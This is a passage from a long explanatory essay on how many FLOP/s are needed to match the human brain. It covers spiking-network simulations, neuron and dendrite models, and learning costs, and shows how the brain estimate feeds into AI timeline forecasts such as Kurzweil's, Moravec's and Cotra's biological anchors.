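Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, which leaves at most 25 bytes per synapse, so the bottom row is realistic for current software. None of these totals depends on the firing rate.

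Programs can save memory by using shorter addresses for neurons on the same processor, or by not storing connections at all. NVIDIA describes a program from the University of Sussex that regenerates a neuron's connections each time that neuron fires. A single GPU could use it to simulate a model of the macaque visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Storing the synapses at 24 bytes each would have taken up 580 gigabytes. Golosio and colleagues, who did store the connections, spread the same model over 32 GPUs. Regenerating connections takes extra computation for every spike, so it works best when neurons fire rarely. It doesn't suit networks that learn, because changed weights have to be stored.

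It is unclear how much the Fudan program stores about each synapse. Its GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory, less than 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu and colleagues describe tables that hold the source, type and weight of every connection, which would fit more easily if there were really 24 trillion synapses. But Golosio and colleagues say that the model doesn't store information about individual synapses.

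### Hardware designed for spikes

Neuromorphic computers, such as SpiNNaker, have chips and connections designed for networks of spiking neurons. They are commonly rated in synaptic operations per second, which are close to synaptic events. Comparing this rating with the brain's 10^14 or so events a second also requires knowing how many synapses the machine can hold. A machine rated at 10^14 operations a second with room for 10^11 synapses would reach its rating only if every synapse received 1,000 spikes a second. It could match the brain's total number of events, but only with a thousandth of its synapses and an impossible firing rate. This check is useful for any system whose makers compare it with a brain, including Intel's Hala Point, Western Sydney University's DeepSouth and Zhejiang University's Darwin machines.

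Measured results show that simulations use far more energy per synaptic event than a real brain does. In the cortex benchmark, SpiNNaker handled 9.6×10^8 synaptic events a second in real time on 12 boards with 48 chips each. At the same number of events per board, 10^14 events a second would take about 1.25 million boards and 60 megawatts. At the best FPGA system's energy use per event, that rate would take about 5 megawatts. Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 femtojoules per event for a real brain, or about 2 to 76 watts at the same rate.

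Newer designs should narrow the gap. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker 2 to fit about ten times as much into the same space and to be about ten times as energy-efficient. Another system, BrainScaleS, has a separate analogue circuit for each neuron. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time and uses 12 nanojoules per event, but it can hold only a scaled-down version of the benchmark network, so its result isn't comparable with the others.

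Published speeds also leave some work out. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) tests chips that keep their memory next to the processor cores, which should help with scattered memory access. Its timings generally exclude copying spikes off the chip, as is standard in such comparisons. In the tests by Golosio and colleagues, turning off spike recording cut run time by an average of 20%.

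### What the simulated brains can do

The largest simulations do very little that a brain does. Modha wrote that IBM's rat-sized network "does not sniff cheese", and explained that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks.

The Fudan team also adjusted its model's synapses until the simulated brain-scan signals followed those of the man whose scans the model was based on. At rest, the average correlation reached 0.93. But the team found these settings with a network of 200 million neurons that had 100 synapses each, and then applied them to the 86-billion-neuron model. The match is therefore not evidence that a model needs 86 billion neurons.

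They also had the man rate how pleasant various pictures were. Nobody has a suitable way to turn pictures into spikes, so instead of the pictures, the team fed the model's visual cortex an input worked out from his own scans and let it spread. A statistical formula fitted to his real brain activity then predicted his ratings from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575. This suggests that signals spread through the model somewhat as they do through his brain, but not that the model can judge a picture.

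Lu and colleagues list large omissions, including the time spikes take to travel and the synaptic changes that produce learning. The 1-millisecond steps also produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within one simulated second, compared with steps of 0.001 milliseconds, and these errors tended to grow in longer runs.

Matching the general pattern of activity is also a weak test. Senk and colleagues point out that equations for average activity can reproduce the main statistics of the benchmark network without simulating individual neurons. Replacing the synaptic weights with their averages also left the measures of correlation unchanged. A simulation can pass such tests even if it has lost details that a working brain needs. No run so far has had to perform a brain's functions, so none can show how many FLOPs per spike are enough.

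Anton Arkhipov, one of the leaders of the mouse-cortex project, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain now look technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take far more experimental data and model building. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Arkhipov co-wrote, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

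## Computation per spike and the full range of estimates

Published estimates range from 1 to about 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, and from about 100 to 20 billion FLOP/s per neuron. Using an average firing rate instead of a peak one lowers the synapse formula's result by a factor of about 100, but choosing a higher value from either range can raise the estimate by as much or more.

### One addition or fifty operations

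The usual minimum is one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, to add the synapse's weight. The program doesn't have to multiply the weight by anything, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition also needn't be very precise. Carlsmith cites several estimates of the information in a synapse's strength, mostly between one and five bits, and guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

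Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 50 FLOPs per event in 2010, as a lower bound. He allowed 1 for multiplying by the weight, 40 for filtering and 10 for learning. The filtering reproduces how the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. His total is:

**2.4×10^14 synapses × 5 spikes a second × 50 FLOPs = 6×10^16 FLOP/s**

At one spike a second, the total would still be 1.2×10^16, so an estimate with a realistic firing rate and a good synapse count can give about the same result as Kurzweil's peak-rate calculation.

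A model can avoid most of Sarpeshkar's 50 FLOPs if the filter is linear, because synapses with the same time constants can then share one filter per neuron. The same reasoning let Brette and colleagues replace a thousand conductances with their sum, and NMDA receptors are again the exception. A shared filter takes about four FLOPs per millisecond, or 4×10^14 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The other 11 FLOPs per event come to 2.6×10^15 FLOP/s at one spike a second, so the total falls from 1.2×10^16 to about 3×10^15 FLOP/s. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed also thought that a model could summarise these changes with little computation or leave them out.

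Simulating the randomness of synapses adds little computation. A synapse releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, but a program can imitate that by drawing a random number from a simple distribution, and most network models leave it out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed neuron models, thought it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some more complicated way. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs per event covers Sarpeshkar's filter and allows for some unexpected computation.

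### What the dendrites compute

Simple neuron models add up all the inputs in one place. In a real neuron, the inputs can interact in the dendrites first. Several inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike, which affects the cell body more than the same inputs would if they were spread across the dendrites. Carlsmith cites recordings in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

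Early attempts to capture this needed only small networks. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 network by Poirazi and Mel that had a layer of units for the dendritic branches and an output unit for the cell body. The network accounted for 94% of the variation in a detailed model neuron's response, compared with 82% for a network without the branches. But studies of this kind predicted firing rates averaged over time, not individual spikes.

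In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues set a harder target. They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, fed it random input through 1,278 synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith worked out what it costs to run, in multiplications each followed by an addition:

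- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million per millisecond
- other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million per millisecond
- total: about 10 million per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s

For 10^11 neurons that makes 2×10^21 FLOP/s whatever the firing rate, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's 2×10^16.

Part of the excess comes from scaling the seven-layer network to all neurons, including the cerebellum's granule cells, which a simpler network could imitate. Counting only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum gives 3.4×10^20 FLOP/s.

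The network's size is also only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, as Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could copy it. They expected someone to find a smaller network for the full model too, and published their data so others could try.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) did find one, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. The seven-layer network keeps no memory between steps, so it must process a window of past input at each one. Their network instead carries a small set of slowly fading variables from one millisecond to the next and updates them with a nonlinear function of the new input. A variant first sums the input from neighbouring synapses into branches. The target was an AUC of 0.991, which means that if one moment with a spike and one without are picked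 at random, the moment with the spike gets the higher predicted probability 99.1% of the time.

The parameter counts in the table are theirs. The FLOP/s figures are rough conversions from those counts, using one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond, which is about right for the seven-layer network.

| Network that reaches the target | Parameters | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | FLOP/s for 1.7×10^10 neurons outside the cerebellum |
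|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 | 3.4×10^20 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5.3×10^8 | 5.3×10^19 | 9×10^18 |
| Leaky-memory network | 53,000 | 1.1×10^8 | 1.1×10^19 | 1.8×10^18 |
| Leaky-memory network with branches | 8,000 | 1.6×10^7 | 1.6×10^18 | 2.7×10^17 |

Three years of work on the same data therefore cut the computation required by a factor of about 1,000. The result still needs over a thousand times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. Better engineering may not remove this difference, because Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions required between 10 and 20 memory variables, where Izhikevich's model has two, and that accuracy dropped sharply without the nonlinear stage. So the detailed model neuron behaves in ways that a simple one can't copy.

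Whether the brain's work depends on that behaviour is a separate question. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test: training a living cortical neuron on a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of computing. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

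### The tree argument

Dario Amodei, an adviser on Carlsmith's project who now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why dendrites can't add much. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to summing a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Since dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function:

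- no dendrites: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs
- ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Ten branches add 11%, and even one branch per input would multiply the cost by only about 11.

The argument works for a program that updates every synapse at every step, but much less well for one that skips quiet synapses. At one spike a second, skipping them cuts the additions from 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond to an average of one. If the program still computes every branch each millisecond, the branches account for most of the computation.

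How many branches a human neuron needs is uncertain. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human cell from layer 2/3 can produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. If we take 25 as the number of branches, each neuron needs about 285 FLOPs per millisecond, which comes to 2.9×10^16 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. If only neurons outside the cerebellum have such dendrites, the total is 4.8×10^15 FLOP/s. A program that skipped quiet branches would need less computation.

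More computation per neuron may also be worthwhile. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) reports experiments on how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between having more neurons and having more complex ones. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best. These networks were artificial, so the result can't show how complex real neurons are, but it is evidence against assuming that the simplest possible neuron is always the most efficient.

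### What learning adds

A person who has learned to tie their shoes can do it without much further learning. But learning is also one of the brain's tasks, so a full estimate has to include it.

Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns, and the proposed learning rules require different amounts of computation. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method used to train most artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because it adds a backward pass to each forward pass. Benna and Fusi proposed synapses with several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates that a network of these synapses needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one variable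 per synapse. He is very unsure of that range, since one program with 30 extra variables per synapse ran only 1.5 to 2 times slower.

Some more powerful learning rules would require far more computation. Second-order gradient methods, for example, also use the curvature of the error, and the computation per learning step grows much faster than the size of the network. Nobody Carlsmith spoke to thought the brain uses these methods.

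Several of his experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, the same range as for transmission. Slow changes should take even less computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, appear or disappear over two weeks. If 4% of 10^14 synapses changed in two weeks, that would be about 3 million changes a second. Even at 30 million FLOPs each, these changes would take about 10^14 FLOP/s in total.

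The range of 1 to 100 applies only if learning happens when spikes arrive. If each synapse needed ten FLOPs every millisecond instead, 10^14 synapses would take 10^18 FLOP/s. This could be true even if learning is slow, because a synapse that changes its strength once an hour may still have chemistry that responds to every fluctuation and determines the change. Konrad Kording, another of the experts, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses.

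Signals that don't travel through ordinary synapses probably matter less to the total. Neuropeptides are large signalling molecules that spread to whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each needed no more computation than a neuron, they would at most double the estimate. In one study Carlsmith cites, a glial cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so glia probably don't do most of the computing.

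### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The next table combines these choices. Each total is the number of synaptic events times the FLOPs per event, plus the FLOPs needed to update 10^11 neurons. The low estimate uses ReLU neurons, the middle one Izhikevich's model and the high one Hodgkin-Huxley.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 2×10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes a second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
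| FLOPs per event for transmission | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| FLOPs per event for learning | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| Synapses, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 2.2×10^15 | 2×10^17 |
| Neurons, FLOP/s | 10^13 | 1.3×10^15 | 1.2×10^17 |
| **Total, FLOP/s** | **2×10^13** | **3.5×10^15** | **3.2×10^17** |
| Total at 100 spikes a second | 10^16 | 2.2×10^17 | 2×10^19 |

Using a peak firing rate is a large mistake, because it multiplies the middle and high estimates by about 60 and the low one by 500. Even with the rate corrected, the high estimate is 16,000 times the low one. The familiar figure of 10^16 FLOP/s falls within that range, a little above the middle.

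The inputs probably aren't independent. If they were, it would be unusual for all of them to be low or all of them to be high, but Carlsmith notes that a brain with complicated synapses is more likely to have complicated dendrites too. The high column also strains the brain's energy supply, which supports fewer spikes when each neuron has more synapses.

The following table varies one input at a time, holding the others at their middle values, to show which inputs affect the estimate most. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

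| Input and the range tried | Range of the input, orders of magnitude | Effect on the middle total, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons, 61 to 99 billion | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average firing rate, 0.1 to 2 a second | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Number of synapses, 10^14 to 10^15 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transmission, 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | 2 | 0.8 |
| Learning, 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | 2 | 1.1 |
| Neuron model, ReLU to Hodgkin-Huxley | 4.1 | 1.7 |
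| Firing rate, average of 1 to peak of 100 a second | 2 | 1.8 |
| Learning updates, every spike to every millisecond | 3 | 2.8 |
| Neuron model, ReLU to 8,000-parameter network | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Neuron model, ReLU to seven-layer network | 8.3 | 6.0 |

The remaining uncertainty about the average firing rate is among the smallest on the list, so measuring the rate ten times more precisely would hardly narrow the estimate. Confusing the average with the peak is as serious as choosing the wrong simple neuron model, but far less serious than misjudging how much computing a dendrite does or how often a synapse must be updated for learning.

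All these rows are based on the assumption that a program has to represent every neuron, which may be wrong. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same signal. A digital computer doesn't need that redundancy to protect against noise.

He also uses a V100 chip to show how inaccurate this kind of counting can be. The chip has 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs 10^14. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000. The same investigator could also underestimate the brain's computing power by choosing a level of description too coarse to reproduce what the brain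 does.

### A check from image recognition

Another method compares the brain with image-recognition programs instead of counting spikes or synapses. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, takes about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. Carlsmith supposes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Under other assumptions, the estimates range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

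That is close to the range in the table above, but the agreement is weak evidence. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and its activity also reflects movement and location. Nobody knows what share of the visual cortex is used for labeling, and Carlsmith admits that his largest allowance for reaching human performance is arbitrary.

### The Landauer limit

Physics offers a ceiling that doesn't depend on how neurons work. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature:

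**20 ÷ (k × 310 × ln 2) = 20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits erased a second**

If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, then 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which would lower this upper limit to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current digital multipliers erase around 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower it to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

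The principle only limits how many bits can be erased. Converting that limit to FLOPs requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit in each useful operation and that one FLOP can do the work of such an operation. Neither has to be true. In theory, a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything if it keeps enough information to reverse each step, so a brain that worked this way could do more than the limit suggests.

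The brain almost certainly doesn't compute reversibly. Reversible computing would take components that waste hardly any energy, and a cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP on anything as useful as one FLOP. At most about 2×10^20 molecules are available each second, which would limit the brain to 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds such arguments about the brain's hardware more persuasive than Landauer's principle, and they depend on it very little.

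If the whole brain ran at the 2×10^21 FLOP/s implied by the seven-layer network, its neurons would have to perform the equivalent of ten FLOPs per ATP molecule, a hundred times more than Christiano thought possible. Much of what that network computes is therefore probably not work the brain does. The limit doesn't apply to simulation, however. Reproducing every molecule may take any number of FLOPs, because calculating what one molecule does can take a computer a great many.

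### Where informed people end up

Carlsmith concludes that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He consulted more than 30 experts, but didn't choose them to be representative, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk leaned towards lower figures.

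Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who settled on 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, warns that a system can look complex just because we don't understand it. The code of a chess-playing program looks intricate to someone who has never heard of chess, but a programmer who knows the rules can write it in a few days. The chemistry inside neurons may look complicated for the same reason. Byrnes also points out that a computer could reach the same result with less work by using methods with thousands of sequential steps, which neurons are too slow to carry out.

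Jacob Cannell, whose 10^14 estimate came up in the LessWrong exchange about firing rates, arrives at a similar figure but doesn't expect computers to improve on it much. He argues that brains are already close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. He thinks a single GPU roughly matches a brain in arithmetic but falls short in memory and bandwidth by a factor of about a thousand. Critics replied that brains and artificial networks could both be wasteful, in which case we can't learn much about the minimum computation needed by comparing them.

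David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, argues for 1,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses. He assumes that each compartment of a neuron has about ten interacting chemical variables, which change in important ways about 100 times a second. His estimate would be much lower for a brain that only had to act and not learn, because these processes are too slow to affect an immediate response, though they can affect what the brain learns from it. His figure isn't fully independent of Carlsmith's, since Carlsmith interviewed him.

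If davidad is right that these variables interact nonlinearly, a program couldn't use exact solutions to skip the time between spikes, as it can with simpler learning rules. But he offers the ten variables and the 100 updates as guesses, and no experiment has yet shown that learning depends on all of them. A new measurement of the average firing rate would change Byrnes's and Cannell's figures but not davidad's 10^17.

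## What the choice of firing rate does to AI forecasts

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when cheap computers will match a brain, how much computation training a human-level AI will take, and how many AI workers the world's chips could run. Because computing power grows exponentially, lowering the brain figure from 10^16 to 10^14 FLOP/s moves a predicted date years earlier, while it multiplies the predicted number of AI workers by 100.

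### How a factor of 100 becomes a number of years

Hardware parity is the date when a given sum of money buys a brain's worth of computation. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every T years, and the brain figure falls by a factor of R, parity comes earlier by:

**T × log₂ R years**

Kurzweil assumed in 2005 that computing power was doubling every year, so changing the estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, would shift his forecast by about seven years. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he put the shift for a factor of 100 at roughly six years, and argued that errors of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would hardly affect his dates.

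That defence is weaker at the growth rates researchers have measured since. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found slower growth over a longer period.

| Rate of improvement | Doubling time, years | Shift from a factor of 100, years |
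|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's assumption | 1 | 6.6 |
| AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 | 11.5 |
| Machine-learning GPUs, older data | 2.07 | 14 |
| All GPUs, older data | 2.46 | 16 |

Even the recent rate averages uneven growth. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

### What $1,000 has bought

Kurzweil changed his date for parity between computers and the brain more than his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1992 he expected a personal computer built for neural networks to reach 2×10^16 calculations a second in 2012 and to match the brain's memory in 2019. In his 1999 book he predicted parity in 2019. AGIRecord, a website that collects old AI predictions, quotes the computer's price as $1,000, while Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes another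 passage that gives $4,000 in 1999 dollars. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach parity "around the year 2023", and he kept that date in 2005.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec used a figure of 10^14 instructions a second and predicted that machines this fast would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he gave a date of about 2030.

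NVIDIA's RTX 5080 graphics card is a convenient test. It launched in January 2025 at $999, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080*. Its speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The table uses the specifications in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Full Specs*.

| Precision | Card's operations a second | Share of a 10^14 brain | Share of a 10^16 brain |
|---|---|---|---|
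| 32-bit | 5.6×10^13 | 56% | 0.6% |
| 16-bit | 1.1×10^14 | 110% | 1.1% |
| 8-bit | 4.5×10^14 | 450% | 4.5% |
| 4-bit | 9×10^14 | 900% | 9% |

If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, $1,000 could buy the same computing power by January 2025 at the latest, within the decade Moravec predicted. If the figure is 10^16, the card is still too slow by a factor of about 90 at 16 bits, and closing that gap would take until about 2036 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for synapses, in which case the date would be about 2033.

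The comparison favors the card because its faster rates apply only to multiplying large blocks of numbers, whereas Moravec counted the general-purpose instructions of an ordinary computer. The $999 price also excludes the rest of the computer.

Prices have also risen. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) reports a US price of $2,200 for the RTX 5080 in October 2026. The cheaper RTX 5070 had a median price of $899.99 in August, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards see drastic rises above retail price* (2026), and StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Review* lists its speed as 3.1×10^13 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers. So $1,000 bought only a little over half as much computing power in mid-2026 as in early 2025. For 16-bit numbers, the computing power $1,000 could buy probably fell back below 10^14 FLOP/s.

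Part of Kurzweil's error came from his hardware forecast and had nothing to do with firing rates or anything else about the brain. The formula in his 2001 essay gives about 5×10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 in 2025, some 450 times what the card does at 16 bits. Most of that gap comes from the essay's stated assumption that computers would soon do mainly "neural net connection calculations", which would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. Without that assumption, the formula gives 5×10^14, within a factor of five of the card. Inflation accounts for part of the remaining gap, since he worked in constant dollars.

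If Kurzweil had assumed one spike a second and changed nothing else, his formula would have predicted parity with the brain in 2016 or 2017, probably several years too early. His high estimate of the brain's computing power partly offset his underestimate of the price of computation.

By Moravec's estimate, the RTX 5080 has too little memory to match the brain, whichever figure is used for the brain's computing power. He allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes, which is about 6,000 times the card's 16 gigabytes.

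### Whose budget?

The choice of $1,000 as the hardware price affects the forecast date more than the choice of firing rate does. Grace (2015), checking Moravec's graph, expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, if not before. That price is higher by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings.

Grace estimated that computing hardware cost $3 per billion FLOP/s in 2015. At that price, 10^14 FLOP/s cost $300,000, which was within a million-dollar budget, and 10^16 cost $30 million. By 2020, a hundred V100 chips at about $10,000 each supplied 10^16 FLOP/s for $1 million. A million dollars could therefore buy enough hardware to match either estimate of the brain's computing power by 2020, three years before the date Kurzweil gave in 2001 and 2005.

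Moravec's forecasts show the same effect. In the 1970s he estimated that matching the brain would take 10^12 operations a second, and he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could achieve this in ten years for a few billion dollars. By 2004 his estimate was a hundred times higher and his forecast had moved to about 2030. The higher estimate explains part of that delay, but he had also stopped expecting a government to pay billions and was instead forecasting when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough.

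Kurzweil's date for the singularity, a profound transformation of human capability that he placed in 2045, also depends on his estimate of the brain's computing power. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the date as the year when newly produced computing capacity reaches a billion times the capacity of all human intelligence, which he put at 10^26 calculations a second. On his trend, a brain estimate 100 times lower makes the date six or seven years earlier. But AI Impacts found no clear reason for his choice of a billion, and a different multiple could move the date much further.

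Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the trained system for a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which trained on about 5 million games of Go. His brain estimate was partly groundwork for a forecast that included the computation needed for training.

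### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote that forecast in 2020. She asked when some project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending to find when the training would become affordable.

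Cotra used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation training would take. For three of them, she assumed that the model needs about as many FLOP as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is the three or four words a person reads in a second. The three anchors differ in their "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

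The last column of the table shows how far each requirement falls if the brain figure is 100 times lower and nothing else changes.

| Anchor | Median training, FLOP | Weight | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 100 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | up to 10,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% | up to 10,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | up to 10,000 |
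| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 100 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | none |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cutting the brain figure by a factor of 100 can lower the neural-network anchors by more than that, because it reduces both the FLOP a model does per subjective second and the data needed to train it. A model that does fewer FLOP per subjective second has fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. If data grew in exact proportion to parameters, the total would fall by a factor of 10,000. The genome anchor sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, so only the computation needed to run the model falls. The evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor did as much computation as a nematode worm, so the human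 firing rate doesn't affect it.

Cotra's median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that after 2025 chip prices would halve about every 2.5 years, algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and spending would double every two years. Together, these trends make training about 2.5 times more affordable each year, so needing a hundred times less compute would bring the date at which training becomes affordable forward by about five years, and needing ten thousand times less would bring it forward by about ten. The median would move by less because the evolution anchor would not change.

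The firing rate is also only one of the adjustments in the model. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 32 years of brain activity comes to 10^24 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the median for the lifetime anchor. The difference must come from other adjustments. One reason for them, according to Epoch AI, is that the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

### The parameter that mattered more

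In February 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened since. It reports that her model predicted 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year but was about 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

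To compare the two errors, we can start from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, assume effective compute grows at a constant rate, and calculate when it reaches the medium-horizon requirement. This simplified calculation ignores Cotra's limits on spending, so the dates are only illustrations.

| Training requirement, FLOP | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
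| 3×10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 3×10^32 (100 times lower) | 2037 | 2029 |
| 3×10^30 (10,000 times lower) | 2033 | 2027 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the forecast date by about ten years, while a hundredfold cut in the compute requirement moves it by four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. The brain figure therefore matters less when progress is faster. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about the anchors: replacing them with a single brain-based one with a horizon of hours to days wouldn't change the result much.

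### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a better estimate of the brain's computing power would not fix this kind of forecast. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they have no graph for the other two, and an estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't provide one.

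Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI must arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that basing a forecast on computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

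The essay includes an invented conversation in which Moravec says that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. Kurzweil made the same argument. Yudkowsky replies that the date may be meaningless even if the arithmetic is right. He also notes that most neurons fire far more slowly than the peak rate, so he is not defending that rate.

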